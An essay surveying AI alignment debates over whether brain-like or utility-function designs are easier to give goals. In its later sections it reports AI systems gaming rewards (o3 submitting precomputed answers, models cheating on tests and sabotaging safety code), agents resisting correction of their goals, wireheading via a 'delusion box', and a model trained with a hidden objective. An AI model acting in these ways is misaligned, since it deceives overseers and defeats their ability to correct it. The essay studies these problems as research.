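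But a de novo program that adds a profit score to a safety score has the same fault, even if nothing else about it resembles a human mind. A humanlike design could also avoid the fault. If engineers scaled the new task scores back to their old range, honesty would again outscore lying by 7 to 5.5. If the machine rejected any answer with a moral score below 5, no increase in task scores could make it lie.

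Not every improvement strengthens the signals. For example, a more accurate task module might give deceit a lower score because it predicts that the customer will sue.

Treatment for Parkinson's disease offers a rough parallel. Some drugs for the disease help patients move by imitating dopamine, a chemical also involved in reward. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that 17 per cent of patients taking such drugs had problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with 7 per cent of patients not taking them. A survey like this can't prove that the drugs are responsible, but the behaviour often stops when patients reduce the dose. This suggests that a treatment aimed at one function can also change some patients' motives when both depend on the same signal.

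### Choices that no utility function fits

Engineers might find every process that drives a humanlike machine's choices and still be unable to summarise them in a utility function. A utility function assigns each option a single number, so an agent whose preferences are determined by those numbers must have consistent preferences. It can't rank one option both above and below another.

People sometimes do exactly that. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

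- The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4. Otherwise, the player loses $1.
- The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16. Otherwise, the player loses $1.50.

On average, each bet is worth about $3.85. People often took the safe bet when they had to choose between the two, but many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

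Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but values it at $3.70 and the long shot at $5. If *u* is that person's utility function, the choice implies

*u*(safe bet) > *u*(long shot)

while the prices imply

*u*(long shot) = *u*($5) > *u*($3.70) = *u*(safe bet)

They can't both be true, so no utility function fits all these answers. A trader could also exploit them by selling this person the long shot for $5, swapping it for the safe bet, which the person prefers, and buying that back for $3.70. The person would again have no bet and would be $1.30 poorer.

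The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from flaws in the experiments. In 1979 they reported their own experiments, which used real money and ruled out several such explanations, but the reversals persisted. One common explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price.

Sotala and Yampolskiy consider whether people's inconsistent choices could be random errors around a true, hidden utility function. They doubt this, and think instead that several competing systems drive human decisions, only some of which resemble utility functions. Preference reversals support their doubt because the reversals mostly go in one direction, whereas random errors should go in both directions about equally often.

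People also have desires about their desires. A drug addict may want a drug and wish they didn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise these problems for machines that try to learn what humans want. A machine with a human architecture would have the same problems in its own goals, so its designers might get different answers depending on how they asked what it wanted.

Goals are also harder to specify if the machine can modify itself. A machine that noticed it was losing money to traders because its preferences were inconsistent would have a reason to make them consistent. But it could do so by always preferring the safe bet or by always preferring the long shot, and its designers might not control which. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Goertzel observed that a reasoning system trying to resolve inconsistent beliefs can end up far from its original beliefs, even when a consistent set closer to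 them exists. He suggested that the same might happen with human values, though it is unclear whether that would be bad.

Preference reversals are among the better-established findings in the psychology of choice, but they are weak evidence that a humanlike machine would have unreliable goals. They are most common between options of similar value, and people can learn to avoid them. In 1990 the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu offered volunteers trades that exploited their reversals, and most soon stopped reversing. A judge who prices bets inconsistently may still never take a bribe, and for safety, a firm refusal to do certain things may matter more than a complete and consistent ranking of everything else.

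### Goals that grow out of experience

The designers of a humanlike machine might specify only its innate rewards (what counts as good or bad for it from the start) and a process for learning from them. Its mature goals would then develop through experience, as a child's do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a model of how innate drives could guide this process.

A learner may end up pursuing something other than what its reward was for. Humans evolved a liking for sweetness, probably because sweet foods such as ripe fruit provided energy. People now make sweeteners with no calories, so sweetness is still rewarding but no longer reliably leads them to food.

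Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal shows how this could affect an AI. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, engineers would first train simple AIs to recognise human happiness and unhappiness, then build the results into more advanced AIs as emotional values, so that these AIs would find human happiness rewarding. Hibbard later withdrew the idea because such an AI could maximise its reward by altering people to be as happy as possible, even against their will.

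The learner may also acquire a slightly different concept from the one its teachers intend. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat an example from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Suppose a machine accepts that painlessly killing someone who would die in a microsecond anyway is no crime if it brings some other benefit. Its teachers might not find that alarming, but if the machine could redefine its units of time so that a thousand years counted as a moment, the same principle would permit killing almost anyone. People share a sense of time that they never have to teach each other, so they might not think to test whether the machine shares it too.

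Good behaviour in tests doesn't rule out such differences. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. An observer would reasonably conclude that its goal is to reach 67, but when it meets 61 it adds 8, making 69. The machine has a separate reflex for each number rather than a general goal of reaching 67, and evolution has not yet produced the right reflex for 61. Tests on 62, 63 and 65 would not reveal this. Yudkowsky uses the example to explain evolution, but learning that rewards one response at a time could have a similar result.

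Human upbringing also gives mixed results. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a few people reason their way to extreme conclusions, such as the view that humanity should become extinct. They think even a fairly small departure from the normal human design might give a machine values that most people would find undesirable. Getting the details right could require an extensive understanding of the brain.

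On the other hand, most children grow up with a working sense of right and wrong, though nobody can write down a complete set of moral rules for them. Developers would also have far more control than parents. They could train the same system a hundred times with different lessons, examine each result and copy the best one. That would help a great deal if their tests covered the situations that mattered, but the adding machine example shows why they can't assume this.

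Brains clearly learn from rewards, and sweeteners show that a reward can stop serving its original function. But no one knows how far a humanlike machine's goals would stray from its designers' intentions. The problem can also affect any system that acquires its goals through training, whether or not it is humanlike.

### Motives inherited from evolution

Copying human intelligence might also mean copying human motives. Evolution favoured motives that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, some of which would be dangerous in a powerful machine.

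An instinct to retaliate is harder to control than a learned strategy of retaliation. A person who is punched on the nose makes fists before any conscious thought. Yudkowsky argues that a young de novo AI would have no such urge and might decide only to stand somewhere else next time. A more experienced AI could work out that hitting back sometimes discourages attackers, but it would hit back only when that served its other goals. An instinct is much less sensitive to whether it is useful, so a machine that inherited it might retaliate even when that defeated its designers' purposes.

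Yudkowsky makes the same point about selfishness. He describes a goal system centred on oneself as a product of evolution, not a feature of all minds. An AI built from scratch would have no selfishness to suppress. Engineers who copied a human mind would copy its selfishness too, and he thought that trying to keep it suppressed was hopeless, especially in a mind that could modify itself.

A machine built without an instinct for self-preservation might still resist being switched off. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running and acquire resources, since both help it achieve that goal. An inherited survival instinct would add a motive that remained even when survival no longer helped with the machine's other goals.

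Status-seeking is harder to detect when people deceive themselves about it. Yudkowsky imagines four equally able people competing to lead a tribe. The first openly wants the perks. The second wants to help the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone else. The third also wants to help, but honestly but mistakenly believes he would do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about her abilities. Nobody has a reason to support the first, the second can't promise anything special, and the tribe may catch the fourth lying. The third can sincerely make grand promises. Over many generations, such contests would favour people who seek power and sincerely believe they do it for others.

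This trait would be difficult to find in a machine. Designers could ask whether it wanted more control for its own sake, but it might answer no without lying, and in that case even a perfect lie detector would not help.

Yudkowsky thought an AI was very unlikely to evolve this bias by accident, because it would have to compete and cooperate with others, have chances to lie, and have something like facial expressions that reveal what it really believes. Engineers who copied a human mind could reproduce the bias without recreating any of those conditions.

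There is good evidence that many people overrate themselves. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson reported that 93 per cent of his American participants placed themselves in the more skilful half of drivers, as did 69 per cent of his Swedish ones. But the evidence doesn't show that competition for leadership caused this bias. Yudkowsky's story about a tribe makes that explanation plausible but doesn't test it.

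Power may bring out further motives. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite psychological research showing that people who feel powerful place less value on those with less power and see them as objects to manipulate. They also tend to ignore social norms and feel less compassion for people who are suffering. Experimenters can give volunteers only a little power for a short time, so this is weak evidence about rulers and weaker evidence about machines. But many people in history became more ruthless once nobody could stop them.

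According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, J. Storrs Hall defended self-interest, arguing that a community can reward and punish a creature that wants something for itself, while one with no self-interest is hard to punish. Human societies rely on this, using laws and trade to keep selfish people peaceful. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that similar arrangements might be enough for machines with humanlike motives and near-human intelligence. These arrangements would fail with a machine powerful enough to evade punishment and do without anything humans could offer.

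A simpler answer is to copy human intelligence and leave out the unwanted drives. Sotala and Yampolskiy find it plausible that humanlike machines could be designed to avoid problems such as the abuse of power. How well this would work depends on how separate the drives are from the rest of the mind. Yudkowsky urged caution about removing parts of the human design that look dispensable, because they may also do something more general, as the brain area that recognises faces may.

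Pain shows how one part of a mind can have several functions. According to Yudkowsky, it discourages whatever thought or action led to harm, signals damage to the body, and shifts attention to making it stop. He thinks an AI could do all of this through conscious reasoning instead. But engineers who deleted pain from a copy of the human design would lose all these functions unless they knew to replace each one.

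Deleting some drives could also make others more dangerous. In humans, other instincts limit selfishness. Yudkowsky warned that a machine with self-interest as its only ultimate goal would lack those limits and be selfish in the way a bacterium is. He doubted that even the best evolutionary psychologists knew enough to copy these limits.

A patient known as SM shows that a human drive can be partly separated from intelligence. A rare disease destroyed her amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear. Her intelligence remained in the normal range, but she showed almost no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. She also became poor at judging whom to trust, and people threatened her with weapons more than once. Some of her fear remained, because she panicked when researchers had her inhale air rich in carbon dioxide. It may therefore be possible to leave a drive out of a humanlike AI, but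 one person's brain damage is a poor guide to what skilled engineers could do. The case suggests that they would need to look for side effects and for other sources of the same drive.

### Taking familiar behaviour for familiar motives

Designers' minds evolved to understand other people, which can mislead them about machines. Yudkowsky argues that people automatically make assumptions about other minds. Because humans were the only intelligent beings our ancestors met, people get no warning when these assumptions stop working.

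He gives the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic. It might do the job well for months, and onlookers might assume it cares about the people in the cars and on the pavements, as a human controller would. But if it values only the flow of traffic, it could start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would do this because nothing in its goals counts against killing them, not because it hates them or fanatically believes that traffic matters more than they do.

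The same instinct can make people worry about the wrong failures. In another scenario, a person who hates technology removes some of the traffic AI's memory. The AI might detect only that it has too little memory to model traffic, even if observers expect it to feel attacked and plan revenge. Yudkowsky complained that films had taught people to fear resentment and rebellion in machines. Designers with those fears might prepare for a revolt and overlook a badly chosen goal.

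A humanlike machine could be especially misleading because many of people's expectations about it would be correct. If it hesitated over hard choices and explained itself in familiar terms, its designers might stop checking whether its motives were familiar too. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AGI could appear to have adopted human values while very different processes drove its behaviour. It might then behave unexpectedly if its situation changed enough.

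Plenty of evidence shows that people readily see human motives where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Nearly all the viewers described the shapes as characters that chased, fought or hid from each other. It is much less certain that AI engineers would make a comparable mistake after months of careful testing.

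This explanation is also a stronger argument against humanlike behaviour than against a humanlike architecture. If a machine's motives worked like a person's, the designers' instincts would often be right, which is partly why Shanahan thinks a humanlike design is worth considering. The danger is greatest when a machine acts like a person for different reasons. Designers can reduce that danger by testing situations in which the machine's reasons and a person's would lead to different actions, such as an empty crossing and a crowded one for the traffic AI. An unfamiliar design would not fully protect designers from the same mistake, since people attribute motives even to triangles.

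## Would a cleaner, less humanlike design be easier to give a goal?

Competing motives, inconsistent preferences and inherited drives count against a humanlike machine only if some other machine would be easier to direct. The alternative early authors had in mind was an AI with a utility function. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) describe a future AI whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs". They contrast it with the reinforcement learners of their day, programs whose only goal was to collect as much reward as possible.

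### A world model, a utility function and a planner

In this design, a world model predicts what would follow from each available action, and a planner uses those predictions and the utility function to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

chosen action = the *a* with the largest Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over every outcome s

- a is an available action, and s is an outcome it might have.
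- P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the machine takes that action, according to the world model.
- U(s) is the utility of the outcome.

Suppose such a machine heats a care home overnight. Its utility function gives 1 to comfortable rooms, 0.2 to rooms that are too cold and 0 to rooms that are too hot. During the evening it receives a more accurate weather forecast.

| Forecast | Heating | Comfortable | Too cold | Too hot | Expected utility |
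|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Low | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.76 |
| Old | High | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 |
| New | Low | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.44 |
| New | High | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.90 |

The machine switches from low heating to high, but its three utilities stay the same. In the car-selling machine, a stronger task module gave sales more weight against honesty. A better forecast can't shift this machine's priorities in that way, because it changes only the probabilities. An engineer can also learn the machine's goal by reading its three utilities.

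Chess programs show that a design like this can work. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives chess as a case where designers know the environment completely, so they can program the model in advance and state the goal in its terms. A chess program can therefore identify checkmate reliably. The physical world is harder because nobody can program a full model of it, so the machine has to learn most of the model.

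### Keeping the goal

With a separate utility function, researchers can also try to prove that a machine will keep its goal. Suppose the care-home machine could replace its utility function with one that gives 1 to every outcome. It would then have no reason to heat the building, and the rooms would get too cold. But the machine uses its current function to decide whether to make the swap. That function gives the cold rooms 0.2 and carrying on as before 0.9, so the machine has no reason to swap.

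It therefore matters which function the machine uses to judge its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless only if an agent foresees how the change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its current utility function. Hibbard proves a similar result under some standard assumptions, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* extends it to an agent's rule for weighing the near future against the distant future.

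A humanlike mind could protect its goals too. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children. With the explicit design, however, engineers can say exactly what the machine is protecting, which they would need to do before they could prove anything about it.

This stability is dangerous if the goal is wrong. Suppose the designers realise that cold rooms are dangerous for frail residents and want to lower the utility of a cold room from 0.2 to 0. The machine has a reason to resist the correction, because it would then sometimes make choices that are worse by its current utility function. Armstrong (2015) argues more generally in *Motivated Value Selection* that preserving its own values helps an agent achieve almost any aims, so agents with most value systems would resist later updates. The designers would need to get the goal right at the start or find a way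 to make the machine accept corrections.

### Deciding what to write

A separate utility function gives designers a place to put the goal, but they still have to write it. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that nobody knows how, because human values are too complex for any moral theory yet proposed. They imagine a very powerful genie that will enforce whatever principles people give it, exactly as stated, throughout the universe. Then they consider what it would do with some well-known theories:

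- If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that each repeat one blissful experience forever.
- If told to minimise human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone.
- If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground.

Combining several values doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to decide how to trade them off. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses proofs by ethicists that some sets of plausible principles cannot all hold at once. Maximising total well-being, for instance, can conflict with maximising the average. Ten people with a well-being of 10 each have a total of 100, while a hundred people with a well-being of 2 each have a total of 200. A machine that maximises the total would choose the larger population, even though its average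 is 2 instead of 10, while one that maximises the average could raise it by removing anyone who falls below it. Eckersley concludes that an AGI should not have a utility function.

Even a single everyday rule is hard to translate into code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers the rule "don't deceive". A programmer might define it as not communicating anything one believes to be false. That definition misses lies of omission and statements that are literally true but misleading, both of which a child learns to recognise without a definition. A more intelligent machine would not necessarily correct the error, because it might understand what the programmer meant and still follow the definition as written.

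The genie makes specifying a goal look as hard as possible, because it has unlimited power and never accepts a correction. A machine with a limited job and an off switch could do useful work with a much cruder goal. Sotala and Yampolskiy also ask for less than a full theory of value, wanting to secure some very basic values, including the survival of humanity and a ban on forcibly reprogramming people's brains. Designers wouldn't have to settle moral philosophy first, though they would still have to define "forcibly".

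### Measuring something else

The care-home machine can't observe comfort directly. If its utility function refers to the reading on a thermostat, warming the thermostat with a small lamp scores as well as warming the rooms and uses much less energy. The reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A proxy works as long as improving it also gives people what they want, but a better planner is more likely to find ways to improve the proxy alone.

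Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied an extreme case, which Hibbard describes. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. Using the box gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step, if the box exists. Suppose the agent thinks that it exists with probability *p*, and that honest work earns 0.8 on average. The value of each choice then has a limit:

using the box: at least *p*

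not using it: at most 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.5, honest work could be worth up to 0.9, so the agent may well avoid the box. When *p* is above about 0.83, the box is certain to be better. The agent can explore until it is nearly sure that the box exists, so it will eventually choose to deceive itself. The incentive is clear, although Hibbard notes that Orseau and Ring's arguments fall short of complete proofs.

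His solution is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. Such an agent would know that the lamp had warmed only the thermostat. He took the idea from people. When his dogs are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are, not about what he can see or hear. Watching a film changes his observations but not his beliefs about the dogs. One of the main proposals for a clean design therefore copies a feature of human motivation.

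The solution creates a new task for designers. They write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what the agent should look for, perhaps with text or pictures. Hibbard accepts that the description may not match anything in the model the agent eventually learns.

### A goal that loses its meaning

A goal description that matches an agent's model of the world at first can stop matching when the agent improves that model. For example, engineers might define a comfortable room by its temperature, and temperature by the movement of atoms. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what happens when an agent with a goal like this learns quantum physics. Atoms are not basic objects in quantum theory, so the agent's new model might not include them. The agent could then have no way to apply its goal, even though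 it predicts the world better than before.

De Blanc tested a possible remedy on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program searches for a translation between the two models that matches their predictions of what each move will do and what the agent will see as closely as possible. The value of each new square is then the average of the old squares' values, weighted by how closely it corresponds to each. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor matched an end of the old one, but the new middle square corresponded about equally to two old squares.

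| New square | Corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old square 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old square 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Old squares 2 and 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Old square 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Old square 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the goal de Blanc chose, the translation gives the result most people would expect. The last column shows what the same translation does to a different goal. The agent now gives the middle square half the full score, although its designers never mentioned a middle square. They might have meant "one step from the left-hand end" or "just left of centre". Both descriptions fit the same square in the old model, so the designers had no reason to choose between them.

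De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model. An agent could avoid the problem by never replacing its original concepts, but then it might have to describe new discoveries in unsuitable terms. People face the same difficulty, yet they still wanted warm rooms after physicists revised their account of heat. De Blanc suggests studying how people manage this.

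### Letting the machine learn the goal

Since writing a goal by hand looks so difficult, some of the same researchers proposed that the machine should learn it. In Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), the complaint about reinforcement learning is that it can only produce agents that maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from them. His alternative is to give the agent many possible utility functions and a probability that each is the right one. The agent then acts on their weighted average:

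value of a history h = Σ P(u | h) × u(h), summed over every candidate function u

Suppose the care-home machine assigns a probability of 0.8 to the view that residents care only about warmth, and 0.2 to the view that they care only about quiet. A noisy heater scores 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, for an average of 0.8. A quieter, weaker heater scores 0.85 on both, so the machine chooses that one. If the residents' behaviour later raises the probability of the first view to 0.95, the noisy heater's average rises to 0.95 and the machine switches to it. The machine changes its choice in response to evidence about the residents, without anyone editing its goal.

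Someone still has to write the rule that turns evidence into probabilities. If a resident never complains about the cold, she may be comfortable, or she may not want to make a fuss. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the weighted average is equivalent to a single utility function that never changes, so the designers have to specify something different but just as fixed. Learning also takes time, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that a powerful machine would have to behave safely from the beginning, before it had worked out what people value.

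### What a proof can establish

An AI that rewrites its own code many times might slowly drift away from its goal. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property, could in theory prevent this. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a design called the Gödel machine, which has one part that pursues its goals and another that looks for improvements to the machine. The second part can rewrite any of the code, including its own, but only after it has proved that the change will help the machine achieve its goals.

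The proof depends on a description of the machine and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Cryptographers have proved that certain communication protocols were secure, and attackers later broke into systems that used them. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions didn't hold in practice. MIRI therefore treats a proof about an AGI as very strong evidence of safety, not as certainty.

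Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, doubt that anyone will prove that an AGI is safe. A proof would probably require major advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require a formal definition of friendliness, and perhaps a formal definition of the physical world, for which physicists don't yet have a complete and consistent theory. They recommend trying to improve the odds that an AGI will be safe instead.

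Self-reference causes a further difficulty, which MIRI calls the Löbian obstacle. A machine might design a successor that acts only when it can prove the action is safe. To approve the successor, the machine would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent formal system can prove this in general about a system as strong as itself. The machine could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but if this were repeated, each generation would have a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky said that later work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements left researchers "possibly a little less confused" about machines that reason about themselves.

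A proof also can't show that the goal was worth preserving. If the care-home machine has the wrong number for cold rooms, a perfect proof guarantees that it will keep that number. Sotala and Yampolskiy still think verification is worth attempting, because they see no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

### Why today's systems don't fit the design

*How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes two expectations about neural networks. An engineer might see them as tools for recognising things and expect someone to attach a separate, more conventional program that has a goal later. A biologist might point out that the brain uses similar cells for perception and motivation, and expect networks to develop motivation in much the same way as they learn to recognise dogs.

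So far, the biologist's picture fits better. Each small correction in training adjusts a network's connections so that its future output will score higher. The scoring rule is part of the training software, and the finished network doesn't contain a copy of it. The network contains whatever habits, concepts and aims happened to produce high scores, spread across billions of numbers. It has no component that corresponds to U(s), so an engineer can't look up the value it assigns to cold rooms.

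A network can therefore learn a different goal from the one its training rewards. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with a video game called CoinRun. They trained a network to run and jump past obstacles, and rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and going to the end had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards did not favour either goal.

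Varying the coin's position during training greatly reduced the problem. This fix was easy once the researchers knew which two goals the network might confuse. But developers of a general system can't list all the goals that would fit its training equally well.

More recent models sometimes pursue a high score even though they can tell that their users want something else. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and submitted that instead. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it said no all ten times.

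Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks could also begin to behave badly elsewhere. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour worsened in other settings too. For example, when asked to help with code for research on AI safety, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It cheated just as readily, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both versions, so they can't by themselves explain what the model learned to aim for. The personas that models pick up from human writing may be part of the explanation.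 The researchers had chosen tasks they knew to be vulnerable, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

Even when developers notice bad behaviour, they may not know what caused it. If a model keeps going beyond what its users have authorised, it may have learned to value finishing a task above respecting limits, or it may have misjudged where the limits were. Tests could reveal the behaviour before release without showing which explanation was right. With an explicit utility function, engineers could at least check how much weight the machine gave to staying within its limits.

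Developers can sometimes learn more by looking inside a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score AI answers. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to the model failed. Finding one planted objective is much easier than showing that a model has no other unwanted aims.

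### Is likeness to humans to blame?

These cases suggest an objection to the claim that a humanlike architecture makes goals harder to specify. The difficulties came from motivation that the system learned for itself and that engineers couldn't easily read. Brains have this kind of motivation, but so did the CoinRun network, which had no evolved drives and wasn't trained on human writing.

The claim runs together two differences that can vary separately:

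| | Humanlike architecture | Unhumanlike architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Goal written by designers and easy to read | A workspace like LIDA's with an explicit rule that can veto any action | A world model, utility function and planner |
| Goal learned and hard to read | A copy of the brain's learning system | The CoinRun network and, for the most part, today's language models |

The early writers compared the bottom left of the table with the top right, which differ in both row and column, so they couldn't tell which difference mattered. Later evidence points mainly to the difference between the rows.

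A defender of the claim can reply that this shows only that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is also a poor choice. A brain-like design could still be worse than a clean one. Some of the claim's supporters do say deep learning is a poor choice. In a comment quoted under the Slate Star Codex post, MIRI's Nate Soares described the designs that people could align with their goals as a small target among all possible ones, and hoped developers would choose from designs "more understandable and reliable than what's possible in AI today". In the same discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that very tangled motivations would help an AI extend its values sensibly to new cases, since simplicity usually works best for that in machine learning.

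The reply is sound within limits, but it relies on a comparison with a machine that nobody has built. Chess programs have clean goals because their designers can write the world model by hand. A general system has to learn its world model, and so far only training large neural networks has produced very broad knowledge. De Blanc points out that programmers can assign utilities by hand only if they understand the model's concepts, and they may not understand concepts the agent learned from experience.

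The CoinRun problem could then return in another form. Suppose engineers write a utility function that gives 1 for touching a coin, and attach it to a model that learned what a coin is from levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The model's concept of a coin might be a concept of the end of the level. If so, the machine would run past a coin placed elsewhere, even though the engineers had written the correct goal.

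Keeping the goal separate from the planner would still have some value in such a system, because improving the planner would not change how much weight the goal gave to honesty or safety. More training can change a language model's aims along with its skills. But the main reason to expect a clean design to be easier to direct was that engineers could be sure what the goal meant just by reading it, and they could no longer do that here.

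Sotala and Yampolskiy were more cautious in their survey. They thought a machine that learned human values explicitly would be the most reliable option, if anyone could make it work, and that a humanlike architecture would be less reliable but possibly easier to build.

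## Would a humanlike mind learn human values more easily?

Nobody has managed to write down human values in full, yet nearly every child acquires a working version of them. People who favour a humanlike design therefore argue that if the rules are too complicated to write, engineers might do better to copy the kind of mind that learns them.

### What a child brings to the lesson

Children start helping others early and need little instruction to do so. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello let 18-month-olds watch an adult struggle with simple tasks, such as reaching for something he had dropped. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, although nobody praised or rewarded them. They rarely picked up the object if the adult had thrown it down on purpose.

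In 1981 Judith Smetana asked children aged roughly two and a half to five about misbehaviour at nursery. They tended to think that hitting would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that sitting in the wrong place would be fine without a rule. Many adults would struggle to define that difference, and probably no one had explained it to the children.

Upbringing can't be the whole explanation, because the same lessons have different effects on different learners. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to eat with a spoon and obey spoken commands, but she never learned to talk. The experiment was about skills rather than morals, but cats and dogs raised in human families also learn very little ethics.

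Whatever children are born with must also be fairly compact. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes for the whole body, and the part that prepares a child to learn values must be far smaller. Engineers couldn't simply copy that part into a program, because it works only through living cells. But its small size suggests that the starting point for human values is much simpler than the values themselves.

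A machine that learned as humans do would still learn whatever values its teachers taught. Children in slave-owning societies, for example, mostly grew up accepting slavery. The argument therefore supports the hope that a machine could acquire recognisably human values, but it doesn't show that those values would be good.

### Proposals for copying the learner

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe several versions of this idea. Artificial neural networks can learn to categorize cases without being given a rule, and some categorize them much as people do, so they might also learn moral principles that nobody can state. Other proposals draw on virtue ethics, which treats good conduct as a matter of character. Virtue ethicists hold that no definition of a virtue covers every case, so people have to learn virtues through habit and practice. A machine that learned as people do could learn them the same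 way.

Goertzel's proposals reproduce human memory systems and the stages of children's moral development. LIDA, with its competing coalitions, is a similar design. Mark Waser went furthest, suggesting that engineers study what evolution produced and build something as close to the human model as they can.

The main alternative in the survey is value learning, in which a machine infers what people want and acts on it. Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer this approach because such a machine could consider what people would have wanted if they had known the consequences. But the approach may be impossible to carry out. In one version, the machine would have to model the values of everyone on Earth, and how those values would change as people learned more and influenced each other. Engineers building a humanlike mind can copy mechanisms that already exist, but copying them closely enough to reproduce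 human values reliably seems hard.

This is why they judged a humanlike architecture less reliable than value learning but possibly easier to build. They added that its promise depends on how fragile human values are, meaning how badly things go if a machine gets them slightly wrong. They had no way to measure this fragility, so their ranking is an informed opinion.

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) focuses on when a machine learns its values. Developers usually train a powerful model on huge amounts of data and only then teach it to behave. Minai compares this to civilising an adult raised by wolves, except that the model already has vast knowledge. He would instead teach values in stages, each suited to what the machine can do at the time. By analogy, a child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult.

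He also wants people and machines to be able to understand each other's minds. We can't imagine what it is like to be a bat, but we know why a bird flies off when we approach, because we run from danger too. We would lack even that basis for understanding a machine with unfamiliar senses and drives.

Minai's goal is an agent whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals. That standard may be too low for a machine. If a machine makes ten million decisions a day and one in a million is unacceptable, it will do ten unacceptable things a day.

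### Can we reason about a machine from people?

Jilk, Herd, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, think that what psychologists know about people is also evidence about neuromorphic AI, because its designers work from models of human cognition. AI researchers often warn against anthropomorphic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about a machine from how people behave, but Jilk and colleagues think this warning doesn't apply to neuromorphic AI.

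Jilk and colleagues also deny that neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than other kinds. They argue that nobody could fully verify any AGI, so engineers could not prove a cleaner design safe either. The real world is too unpredictable, and no one can compute in advance whether every action will be acceptable. If they are right, the lack of a safety proof doesn't count against brain-like designs in particular, and these designs have the advantage that we can compare them with people.

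Their reply works well against anyone who demands a complete proof, but it is weaker against someone who wants to prove only that one component will never exceed a safety limit, because such a proof is easier when a design has clearly separate components.

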